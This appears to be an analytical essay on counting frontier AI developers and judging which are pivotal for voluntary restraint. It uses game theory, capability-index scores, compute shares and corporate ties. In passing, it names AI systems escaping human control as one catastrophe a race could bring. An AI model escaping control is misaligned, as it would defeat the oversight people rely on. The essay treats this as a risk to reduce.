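# How many players are in the frontier AI race, and which of them matter for restraint

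## Why the number of players matters

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which compete with one another and with other companies in the United States, China and elsewhere. Researchers have worried for years that this competition makes the technology more dangerous. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed unsafe development races among the hazardous social conditions that could contribute to human extinction.

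One remedy is restraint, which means giving up speed for safety by training more slowly, delaying a release, testing for longer, or pausing altogether. If one leading company slows down, how many others must do the same for it to help? If only one other must, the two companies might settle the matter between them, but if nineteen must, some of them will be in countries that do not trust each other, and the agreement will need inspectors.

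The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached by a given date. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is within a stated distance of that level. A trailing developer, or laggard, is a company or state that builds general-purpose models but falls outside that distance. Its lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the trailing developer's current level. The same company can count as frontier or trailing depending on the distance chosen, so a count of frontier developers is hard to interpret without knowing that distance.

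### The prize and the cost of holding back

The largest prize discussed in the literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources great enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for pursuing this advantage before arguing against it. According to that case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. It would automate most labour and speed up research, and the resulting economic superiority would turn into military superiority. The case also assumes that a rival is already racing or soon will be, which gives anyone who accepts it reason to fear coming second.

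Other prizes are more ordinary. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names first-mover advantage, market share and strategic positioning as the private returns to speed. The prize a player is after affects which rivals matter to it. A company that wants customers can prosper in third place but has to watch everyone who sells something similar, while a government that expects the winner to dominate the world cares mainly about whoever might win.

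Who counts as a player also helps to explain a disagreement over whether a race is happening at all. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes AI companies as already in a furious race to AGI and superintelligence, with a risk that they sacrifice safety for the next product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued the same year that an AGI race had not begun. They pointed to low government investment in frontier systems, to talent that still moved between laboratories and countries, and to the many open-weight frontier models, which anyone can download and run. Much of their evidence concerns states, so both descriptions could have been right, the first about companies and the second about states.

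A player that holds back gives up whatever it would have gained by moving faster. Mengesha describes society's capacity to absorb AI failures as a public good whose benefits are spread over many people, while the burden falls on those who slow development, narrow deployment or pay for standby capacity. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about markets. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture their full benefit, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to others.

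How much a company loses by delaying also depends on what its rivals do. If every company delays by three months, their order stays roughly the same, but a company that delays alone gives every competitor three months to gain on it. Anthropic has acknowledged this. Mengesha notes that the company has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Each additional capable developer is one more that could trigger such a clause.

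### Two games

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, sort collective action problems by whether individual and collective interests diverge or converge, and find that the problems are generally easier to handle when interests converge. The two games tabulated below illustrate the difference. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

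The prisoner's dilemma is the standard picture of a race. These are the numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the view of those who favour racing:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Trust does not help here, because even a player who is certain the other will hold back gains by racing.

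Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table's payoffs are wrong. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser, for example through AI systems that escape control or a preventive war by a frightened rival. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a narrow lead brings domination. A rival could steal the leading model, train its own system on the leader's outputs, or sabotage a data centre. They conclude that with these payoffs, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

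That last step is weaker than it sounds. With 3 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint, a player who is sure of the other is merely indifferent, and a player with any doubt at all still does better to race. The argument needs joint restraint to be worth strictly more than a solo lead. Changing one payoff in the original table is enough, from 3 to 5 for joint restraint:

| | B holds back | B races |
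|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. A now prefers to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races. Large gains from cooperation produce this change, because a reckless winner would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else. If joint restraint allows a valuable technology to arrive without a disaster, sharing in the benefits can be worth more than winning a dangerous race.

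Both companies holding back is now a stable outcome, but so is both racing. Which one occurs depends on how confident each company is that the other will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. If joint restraint were worth 8 instead of 5, *p* would only have to exceed one third.

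Extra players make that confidence harder to reach. Suppose a single racer spoils the outcome for those who hold back, and each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest. A should hold back if it has one rival, but if it has four, the chance that all four hold back is about 66 per cent, just under the two-thirds A needs, so it should race. The payoffs are invented and real rivals watch each other, so this example only illustrates an intuition, which researchers have since examined in formal models and experiments.

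Players who prefer cooperation may still fail to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players did not know where the threshold was or what crossing it would do, investment collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. AI developers do not know where their threshold is either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that when one player races, its rival becomes more likely to race, though they take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race regardless.

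### How separate efforts combine

The arithmetic with four rivals rests on the assumption that one racer is enough to ruin safety for everyone. Whether that is true depends on the kind of safety at stake. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules by which individual contributions combine into a public good. The amount of the good equals the sum of all contributions under summation, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-shot rule. If five companies put in 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1 units of care, the public gets 33 units under summation, 1 under weakest-link and 9 under best-shot.

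The value of published safety research is roughly the sum of its useful results, which are shared by everyone. A company that publishes nothing doesn't reduce that total, so the players who matter here are the ones with large research budgets.

Security against misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that bad actors can exploit. Every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model therefore matters, however small its market share, and the least careful of them matters most.

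The search for a reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control could be a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds such a method and publishes it, the others need not find it themselves, and the relevant number of players may be one. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a related idea from the economist Mancur Olson, the "privileged group" of actors who have enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a public good whatever others contribute. But a published method protects nobody until developers use it, and if a single unsafe system can do the damage, adoption is again a weakest-link problem.

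Real cases can fall between the sum and the weakest link. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest link. If the weights decline gradually, the careless developer does the most harm but does not determine the outcome alone.

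The rule also affects how people behave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. A player who shirks under the weakest-link rule lowers the total for everyone, himself included, whereas a player who expects somebody else to make the best shot can contribute nothing and still benefit. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because the AI industry offers a separate prize for getting ahead of the other players, which a public-goods experiment does not include.

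The fastest developer sets the pace of the frontier, so the best-shot rule works against restraint. Slowing the frontier is a weakest-link task that requires restraint from every developer able to take the lead. If the leader pauses for a year while a rival four months behind continues at its old speed, the rival catches up after four months and then advances the frontier itself. The year-long pause therefore delays the frontier by only four months. The delay would be longer if the rival's progress had depended on the leader's work.

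### Measuring distance from the frontier

That calculation requires a measure of how far apart developers are. A widely useful one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score. The score is based only on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The index used nearly 40 of them at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Different models have taken different tests, so the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only comparisons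 between models are meaningful. On Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress.

Every score except the two anchors has an error band. Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in that data, scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier, scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. We can't tell from these figures which is stronger. A margin of three points either way represents more than two months of progress at the current rate, so the index is much better at distinguishing developers a year apart than developers a month apart.

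The error bands don't capture every source of error. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four skills, arguing that a single axis hides real differences. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and denies that any existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. This last objection matters less for a lag measured in months, which requires only the date when the frontier passed a given score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, offers some outside support for the index. When it replaced the ECI with two other scales, the two main results it rechecked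 kept the same direction.

### Three numbers

The question of how many players are in the AI race can mean three things, and their answers may differ widely.

One count that matters for competitive pressure is the number of developers at the frontier, because these companies can overtake each other as soon as next month. Only three have held the top ECI score since March 2023, but holding the record is the narrowest test of being at the frontier.

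Another relevant number is how many developers could reach a dangerous level of capability. This level, wherever it lies, is fixed, while the frontier keeps advancing. A developer that stays twelve months behind the leader will reach that level a year after the leader does, however far the leader has advanced by then. The number of developers at the frontier can therefore stay the same for years while the number past the dangerous level keeps rising. Weakest-link risks depend on this larger group.

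The remaining difficulty is how many players must agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers across the world agree, holds that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. An agreement may need fewer signatories than the developers it covers, because one government can bind several companies by law. It may also need signatories from well behind the frontier, if they could undermine it. A pivotal player is one whose refusal is enough to make restraint fail or to make it not worthwhile for the others. A field of twenty developers might contain only two pivotal players, or all twenty might be pivotal.

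## How to count unequal competitors

### Headcount

A headcount counts each actor that meets a criterion as one. In the first eight months of 2026, for instance, thirteen companies released at least one model that appears in Epoch AI's table of scored models. Anyone can check that number, and a regulator who has to write to every developer needs it.

The headcount is nearly useless for judging competition. The thirteen include Anthropic, which held the top score of 162.5 at the start of September, and the French company Mistral, whose best release of the year scored 142.5, roughly the frontier level of December 2024, yet each counts as one player. The headcount also changes for reasons that have little to do with the race. A start-up that trains one modest model adds a player, and a slightly looser criterion, such as having any scored model since 2023, takes the list past twenty.

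### Counting within a band

One method counts only the companies whose best model scores within *d* points of the top score. The table below applies this rule to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 and converts points to months at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Distance below the top score | Equivalent in months | Companies within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| 5 points | 4 | 2 |
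| 5.5 points | 5 | 4 |
| 7 points | 6 | 6 |
| 7.5 points | 6½ | 8 |
| 14 points | 12 | 10 |

Widening the cutoff from five points to seven triples the count, and another half point adds DeepSeek and Meta. A writer could therefore choose a cutoff to support either a two-company race or a crowded field. The cutoff should depend on the purpose of the count. Someone planning a six-month pause needs to know which companies could catch up in six months, so they should use seven points.

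Even then, the close cases depend on measurement error. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, misses the five-point band by 0.15 points, while the 90 per cent interval around its score is about five points wide. One could instead count every company whose interval overlaps the leader's, which gives four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Google DeepMind. But under that rule, less precise benchmarks would widen the intervals and so increase the number of frontier developers.

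The count can also fall without any company getting worse. If Anthropic or OpenAI had released a model four points above the record after the September data, the number of companies within seven points would have dropped from six to two. The four companies no longer counted would have found it harder to take the lead, but they would have been just as capable of building something dangerous as before.

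### Effective number

A band still counts everyone inside it equally. Political scientists have a similar problem with parliaments, where two large parties may sit alongside eight tiny ones. In 1979 Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed an effective number of parties that takes size into account:

N = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is one party's share of the votes or seats. If *n* parties have equal shares, each square is 1/*n*², the squares add up to 1/*n*, and N equals *n*. If two parties have 75 and 25 per cent, N is 1.6. The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. It is also the probability that two seats picked at random, allowing the same seat twice, belong to the same party.

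To apply the formula to AI developers, we have to choose what to measure their shares of. Computing power is an obvious choice, because developers need it to do research, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had at the end of 2025, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and other chips are converted to it using their rated number of 8-bit operations per second.

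| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
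| Total | 6.127 | | 100% | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is about 4.5, so the five developers were about as concentrated as four and a half equal ones, which is close to an even field. The same calculation on the estimates for the end of 2024 gives 4.6. The five companies' combined computing power more than quadrupled that year, but its distribution hardly changed.

The medians rest on a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains where each comes from. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converting that to chips requires only assumptions about which Nvidia models it had. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in the answer, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google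 owned, counts 69 per cent of them as running, and assigns 46 per cent of those to DeepMind. That last percentage could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds. Epoch AI calls its corresponding guess for Meta "vibe-sy". The same document puts SpaceXAI at 635,000 rather than 615,000, which doesn't change the result.

The effective number stays between 3.6 and 4.9 across the intervals. The low figure comes from the most lopsided field, with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom, and the high figure comes from the most even field. Either extreme would require several estimates to be badly wrong at once in a particular pattern. The choice of formula matters about as much. Squaring the shares is a convention. Grigorii Golosov proposed an alternative in 2010 that gives more weight to the largest party's dominance, and it yields 4.1 on the medians.

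A more serious problem is that the dataset leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) accepts that they belong in it, and attributes their absence to its researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry. A rough correction can be made using Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That is roughly one million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. If a single Chinese developer had used all of it, the effective number would rise from 4.5 to 5.4. If ten developers had shared it equally, the effective number would be 6.0, although the headcount would have gone from five to fifteen. The one million figure includes some chips that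 do other work, but leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The figures also combine computing power used for research with computing power used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Serving customers brings in money but does not directly advance the frontier. Anthropic was therefore somewhat closer to OpenAI in research capacity than the table suggests, and Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that Google DeepMind had more research capacity than OpenAI. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic could also change by 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether they include the chips that run models a cloud company hosts and sells on the developer's behalf.

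### Effective number by time at the top

Computing power is an input, and a company can have plenty of it without leading. Meta had about a sixth of the five developers' total and has never held the top ECI score. Shares of time at the top give a very different picture. Epoch AI's table contains 18 models that held the overall record between the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2026. Adding up the days by company gives this:

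| Company | Days with the top score | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 80.5% | 0.648 |
| Anthropic | 208 | 16.4% | 0.027 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 3.1% | 0.001 |
| Total | 1,267 | 100% | 0.676 |

The effective number is 1/0.676, or about 1.5. Three companies held the record, but OpenAI held it four-fifths of the time, partly because GPT-4 kept it for the first 352 days. Leaving out those days raises the number to 1.7, and the last twelve months alone give 1.8, so competition for the record has increased a little.

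Reports of rapid turnover are compatible with this low number because they count models rather than companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In eight of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model, so the top position passed from one company to another only nine times.

Eight of those nine handovers were also too close to call, because the 90 per cent intervals of the old and new record holders overlap. This treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the scale's two fixed points, as having an interval of zero width. The exception is OpenAI's o1-mini, which took the record from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024 by more than six points. All three of Anthropic's spells began with a lead of about one point or less. The effective number falls to 1.1 if OpenAI's models were actually better during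 those spells, and rises if the close calls are decided against OpenAI.

Even with perfect scores, days at the top would be an odd thing to count. A company that trailed the leader by a week for three years would have a share of zero, the same as a company that trailed by three years. The count also uses release dates, so a developer that finishes the best model and then tests it for four months gets no credit for that time. This makes a company look like a smaller player for practising restraint.

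The results of 4.5 and 1.5 are compatible because five companies had the means to compete on roughly equal terms, and one of them was usually ahead. The first number suits an argument that any of several rich companies could take over if the leader slowed down. The second suits an argument about how much one company's decisions have set the pace, although it describes the past, and OpenAI had lost the record by June 2026.

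### Pivotal players

Neither number measures a developer's ability to spoil an agreement. If a sixth developer joined the five above with 2 per cent of the enlarged total, the effective number would go from 4.5 to 4.7. Under the formula, a newcomer with a small share *s* multiplies the effective number by about 1 + 2*s*, here 1.04, regardless of what it can do with that share.

Two per cent is still about 125,000 H100-equivalents in this case, more than the roughly 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2023. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, so a company with 125,000 could run a few. If its models were dangerous enough to ruin the others' efforts, an agreement among the original five would achieve little unless it joined.

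Parliaments, for which Laakso and Taagepera designed the measure, show the same thing. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the seats, the effective number is 2.1, which suggests a two-party system. Yet any two of the three can form a majority, so the smallest party has as many possible coalition partners as the others. The measure can also give the same value for very different parliaments. The effective number is 3.0 for three parties with 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the seats, and also for nineteen parties of which one has 55 per cent, three have 10 per cent each and fifteen have 1 per cent each. An agreement that every party must sign would need three signatures in the first parliament and nineteen in the second.

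A player is pivotal if, when every other player holds back, its refusal to do so would undo their restraint. Counting pivotal players means applying this test to each player in turn.

A small example shows what the method requires. Developer A is at the frontier, and B, C and D are three, eight and fourteen months behind it. The four consider a twelve-month pause, which they will regard as a failure if anyone advances the frontier before it ends. A is pivotal because it could do so immediately. B and C are also pivotal, because if either refused and continued at its old speed, it would catch up with A and then advance the frontier before the pause ended. D would need fourteen months to catch up, so the pause could succeed without it. Three developers are therefore pivotal for a twelve-month pause, whereas two would be for a six-month pause and all four for an eighteen-month pause.

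The players' shares of chips don't affect this calculation. The pause would not need D's consent if D could not use its chips to speed up, even if it had more than the other three combined. C might have only 2 per cent of the chips and still be able to make the pause fail.

The method assumes that everyone else holds back, and it gives wrong answers without that assumption. If B and C are both refusing to pause, persuading B alone achieves nothing, because C still breaks the pause. An observer could conclude that B does not matter, and by the same reasoning that C does not matter, although the agreement needs both.

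This measure requires more judgment than the others, which use figures that somebody can look up or estimate. An analyst has to decide what counts as failure, how fast a holdout would progress with nobody ahead of it to copy, and how much cheating the others would tolerate. That tolerance depends partly on temperament and company policy. For instance, because of Anthropic's clause on lowering its safeguards, a capable holdout could be pivotal even if its models never take the lead. Two careful analysts can therefore agree on every lag and chip count but disagree on the number of pivotal players. An agreement still depends on that number, and a rough estimate of it is probably more useful than an exact effective number.

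### When two names are fewer than two players

All four methods start from a list of names and assume that each name stands for an independent decision-maker. The AI industry fits that assumption poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google competes with it through DeepMind. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, another competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Meta has a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI.

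If a tie of this kind were treated as a merger, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would count as one player, and the effective number of players, measured by computing power, would fall from 4.5 to 3.1. Whether to merge them depends on whether one company can decide if the other races.

Teams with the same owner usually count as one player. SpaceX controls SpaceXAI and in 2026 bought the coding company Cursor, whose team now develops models with SpaceXAI's team. SpaceX can promise restraint on behalf of either team, so the two count as one player.

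A company that rents out computing power can stop a tenant only if it supplies so much of the tenant's capacity that the tenant cannot carry on without it, and if the tenant cannot find a replacement in time. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon's own Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025. Colossus 1, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly a fifth of Anthropic's capacity if added to the total for that date, and less after allowing for growth elsewhere. Losing Amazon would cripple Anthropic for a time. Anthropic would also suffer from losing Colossus 1, but it would still have more computing power than it did at the end of 2025.

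Replacing a lost supplier would not be easy in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply had become tight by May and that prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30 per cent. But it also estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a developer could find capacity elsewhere if it outbid the present users. Long contracts also protect developers that rent computing power. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's view that five years is typical, and a supplier that wanted to cut off a developer on safety grounds might have to break such a contract and give up the income.

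Amazon might be able to stop Anthropic because it rents Anthropic chips, but renting chips gives Anthropic no such power over its suppliers. If Google decided to race, Anthropic's restraint would not hold it back, no matter how many chips Anthropic rents from it. Google and Anthropic are therefore two players when counting who could push the frontier forward alone. They could count as one when collecting signatures, but only if Google were willing and able to hold Anthropic to Google's promise.

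A large passive stake in a rival can make the investor more willing to cooperate if the rival holds back, but it does not turn two players into one. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose A owns a fraction *a* of B and receives that fraction of B's payoff, but has no say in how B is run. If B holds back, A gets 3 + 3*a* from holding back and 4 from racing, so A prefers to hold back once its stake exceeds one third. If B races, A gets 4*a* from holding back and 2 + 2*a* from racing, so A prefers to race at any stake short of full ownership. B's own payoffs all shrink in the same proportion, so B still prefers to race whatever A does. Voting rights or a board seat would change the analysis, because they would give A a say in how B is run.

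Financial ties can also make restraint harder. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic for $15 billion a year, which gives SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic's business to keep growing. The lease also gives capacity to a competitor, leaving SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of the roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites by mid-2026. There is little recent sign that such ties dampen competition. Anthropic took the top ECI score in June 2026, a month after signing with SpaceX and while Google was still one of its main suppliers.

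The ties also add the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre businesses, as players. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none, but between them they held the capability record for 97 per cent of the days since GPT-4's release. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have never held it, and a list of frontier developers would leave them out. An agreement that relied on data centres to detect or stop forbidden training runs would still need these three companies' cooperation, unless the US government compelled it.

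## Companies at the frontier from 2020 to 2026

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model, which is a system that learns to predict the next word of a text. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There was no general index of capability, so researchers often compared such models by size. Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters and Google's T5 had 11 billion. OpenAI was the only frontier developer if a model had to be at least a tenth of GPT-3's size to qualify, but there were at least three if ten billion parameters were enough.

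By the end of 2021, at least eight developers had announced a language model with more than 100 billion parameters: OpenAI, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu, DeepMind, and Microsoft and Nvidia, counted as one because they built theirs together. Meta followed in May 2022. But size was already becoming less useful as a criterion. In March 2022 DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that did better on most tests than DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The two took about the same computing power to train, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text. Of the eight developers, only OpenAI and DeepMind were among the five leaders in September 2024.

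*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of this market, traces OpenAI's lead to GPT-1 in 2018. The rapid rise of language models surprised Google's two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, even though Google Brain researchers had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on.

OpenAI regained the sole lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and kept it for nearly a year. In a first draft circulated that September, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which one model had a significant technological lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI took 39 per cent of the money spent on generative AI, and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Google came next with 7 per cent.

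### Fourteen companies past GPT-4

A year after that first draft, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. They used the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The ratings work as in chess. If model A is Δ points above model B, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

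On 12 September 2024 OpenAI's best model had 1316 points, Google DeepMind's 1300, xAI's 1294, Anthropic's 1270 and Meta's 1266. At those scores, users would prefer OpenAI's answer to Meta's about 57 per cent of the time. They would prefer it to the original GPT-4's, which had 1186 points, about 68 per cent of the time. On this one leaderboard, 14 companies were within 130 points of the top that day.

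The number of companies that had surpassed GPT-4 was bound to grow, because trailing developers eventually reach any fixed level. If GPT-4 marked the frontier in March 2023, the companies that had surpassed it by September 2024 were those that took less than 18 months to do so.

Suppose six developers lag the frontier by a steady 0, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 months. Three of them are always within six months of the frontier. But the number that have reached today's frontier will grow from three after six months to four after a year and six after two years, even though none of them has gained on the others.

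Some of the growth between 2023 and 2024 came from companies catching up, because the frontier barely moved during GPT-4's year in the lead while the followers kept working. The rest came from the passage of time. Ten companies were within about twelve months of the top on Epoch AI's scores for September 2026. The count from two years earlier was fourteen companies within 18 months. The time windows differ, and user preferences and benchmark scores measure different things, so the two counts do not clearly show whether the field grew or shrank.

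### Months behind the frontier

The ECI can show how each company's lag has changed over time. Between April 2024 and early 2026 the best scores rose along a nearly straight line, at about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Dividing a company's distance below that line by 1.25 gives its lag in months, so a company ten points below the line is eight months behind. A company's best score stays the same between releases while the line keeps rising, so its lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. The table gives the shortest and longest lags for each of eight companies up to February 2026.

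| Company | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
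| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A negative lag means a company was ahead of the line, which can happen because the line smooths out the jumps in the record.

All eight companies came within six months of the frontier at some point, but only OpenAI always stayed within six months of it. A list of frontier developers based on a six-month cutoff would therefore have changed over time. Anthropic went from its largest lag to its smallest in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind likewise did so with a release in May 2024. A count made the day before either release would have left out a company that qualified a day later.

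Meta's and Mistral's lags were at their largest, and still growing, when the series ended. But the method counts only released models, so it can't distinguish a company that has stopped competing from one that is about to release a much better model.

By 1 September 2026 the order had changed, with Anthropic scoring highest and OpenAI less than a month behind. Moonshot was between four and five months behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek and Meta were a little over six months behind. Meta had narrowed its gap by roughly a year in half a year.

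Mistral's best model of 2026 was 17 months behind by its distance in points, but the frontier had been at the same level nearly 21 months earlier. The figures differ mainly because Anthropic had set the record in June, so the leading model was already almost three months old. The distance in points doesn't include that time. The first figure estimates how long Mistral would take to match a leader that had stopped improving, while the second is the lag as defined at the start.

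### The field in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, publishes a second measure, the Intelligence Index. Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company changes the tests as models improve, so scores are comparable only within a version.

At the start of 2026, three companies were almost level. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported first results on version 4.0 of the benchmark of 50 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google. Google soon took the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported. By the end of April, OpenAI led with 60, and Google and Anthropic had 57. Three Chinese developers were close behind, with Moonshot and Xiaomi at 54 and DeepSeek at 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open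 weights model launches* (2026).

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and moved nearly five points ahead of every other company on Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The others closed most of that gap within six weeks. On 17 July, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed six companies with a model above 50, up from two in early June: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI (54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). Anthropic's lead had shrunk from four points to one. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two companies at a time had been at the frontier of the index.

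The rise from two to six depends on the threshold and on the version of the index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the scores dated 7 June, already showed at least eight companies above 50, but those scores came from older, easier tests. Version 4.1 lowered nearly all the scores and put most of those companies below 50. Some then rose above 50 again with new models. The narrowing of Anthropic's lead is better evidence that the companies had become more closely matched, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

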